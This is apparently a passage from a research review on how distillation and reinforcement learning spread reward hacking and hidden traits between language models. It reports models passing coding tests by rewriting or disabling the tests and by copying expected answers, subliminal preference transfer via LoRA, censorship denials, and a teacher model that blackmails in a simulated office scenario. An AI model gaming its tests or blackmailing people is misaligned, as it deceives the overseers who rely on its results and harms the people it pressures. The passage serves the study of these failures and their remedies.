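A filter that keeps every reply that passes a test also keeps the replies that pass by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences with arithmetic puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. A separate check determines whether the arithmetic is correct.

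The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed, about 1.2% of which were cheats. Students trained on the kept attempts still almost never cheated. After reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, although neither had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and the smaller models that had not cheated before imitation stayed below 20%.

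A test straight after imitation would have missed the problem. Developers who plan further reinforcement learning should therefore apply it to each of the three students and then repeat the comparison.

The behaviour also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, an automated monitor judged 3% to be cheating for the original model and 38% after both training stages. On the puzzles the model had cheated by disabling the test, but here it copied expected answers into its code, so it had learned more than one way to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic and removed the cheating solutions before imitation, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles correctly, the best result of any remedy they tried.

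Even a perfect check of the answers may not be enough. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used a prompt that encouraged cheating, which GPT-4o-mini did 28% of the time, and the researchers kept 146 honest solutions. Training on honest solutions without the prompt raised the rate of cheating, although training on them with the prompt still in place lowered it.

Weights based on outcomes cannot fix this, because the true, equal and shuffled weights are identical when every answer is correct and earns the same reward. A control trained on solutions written without the encouragement could reveal the effect. The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers, since a fifth of the examples included a remark that a test was wrong and some included the idea of working around it. The researchers did not train on the answers alone, so they could not confirm this.

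### How large and how general the effects are

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

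Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, students with the lowest ranks took on the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference. The researchers reported the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each setting, so these figures are close to the maximum possible effect. They did not overturn the finding that a preference can depend on the system prompt.

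The same data can therefore appear harmless in a small trial and still change the student in the full training run. A developer should use the same training method and amount of data in both. Keeping the student close to its starting model does not prevent the problem either. In the experiments with selected pairs, raising DPO's β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the hidden preference stronger, even though a higher β penalises moving away from the starting model more heavily.

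The need for a shared starting model limits transfer through number sequences, although Feng, Springer and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. This limit offers little protection in many actual pipelines, where the models do share a starting model. Ma and colleagues, for example, merged specialists that all came from the same one.

Ordinary text can also pass traits from one model family to another. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained students on other models' answers to 20,000 varied prompts. A Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on topics that the Chinese government censors. A Llama student denied about 1% before training and about 35% after, even though a filter had removed the four examples flagged as sensitive. The behaviour must therefore have come mostly from answers on other subjects, possibly including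 general politics.

Another teacher, Gemma, almost always used blackmail in a simulated office scenario. Training on its answers raised a Nemotron student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%, but a Qwen student's rate stayed at 0–1%. Transfer between model families is therefore possible but hard to predict.

Replacing suspect answers worked better than deleting them. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. Adding 660 honest answers about China to the training data reduced the Llama student's denials to about 5%. Both fixes required Conmy to know which behaviour to look for.
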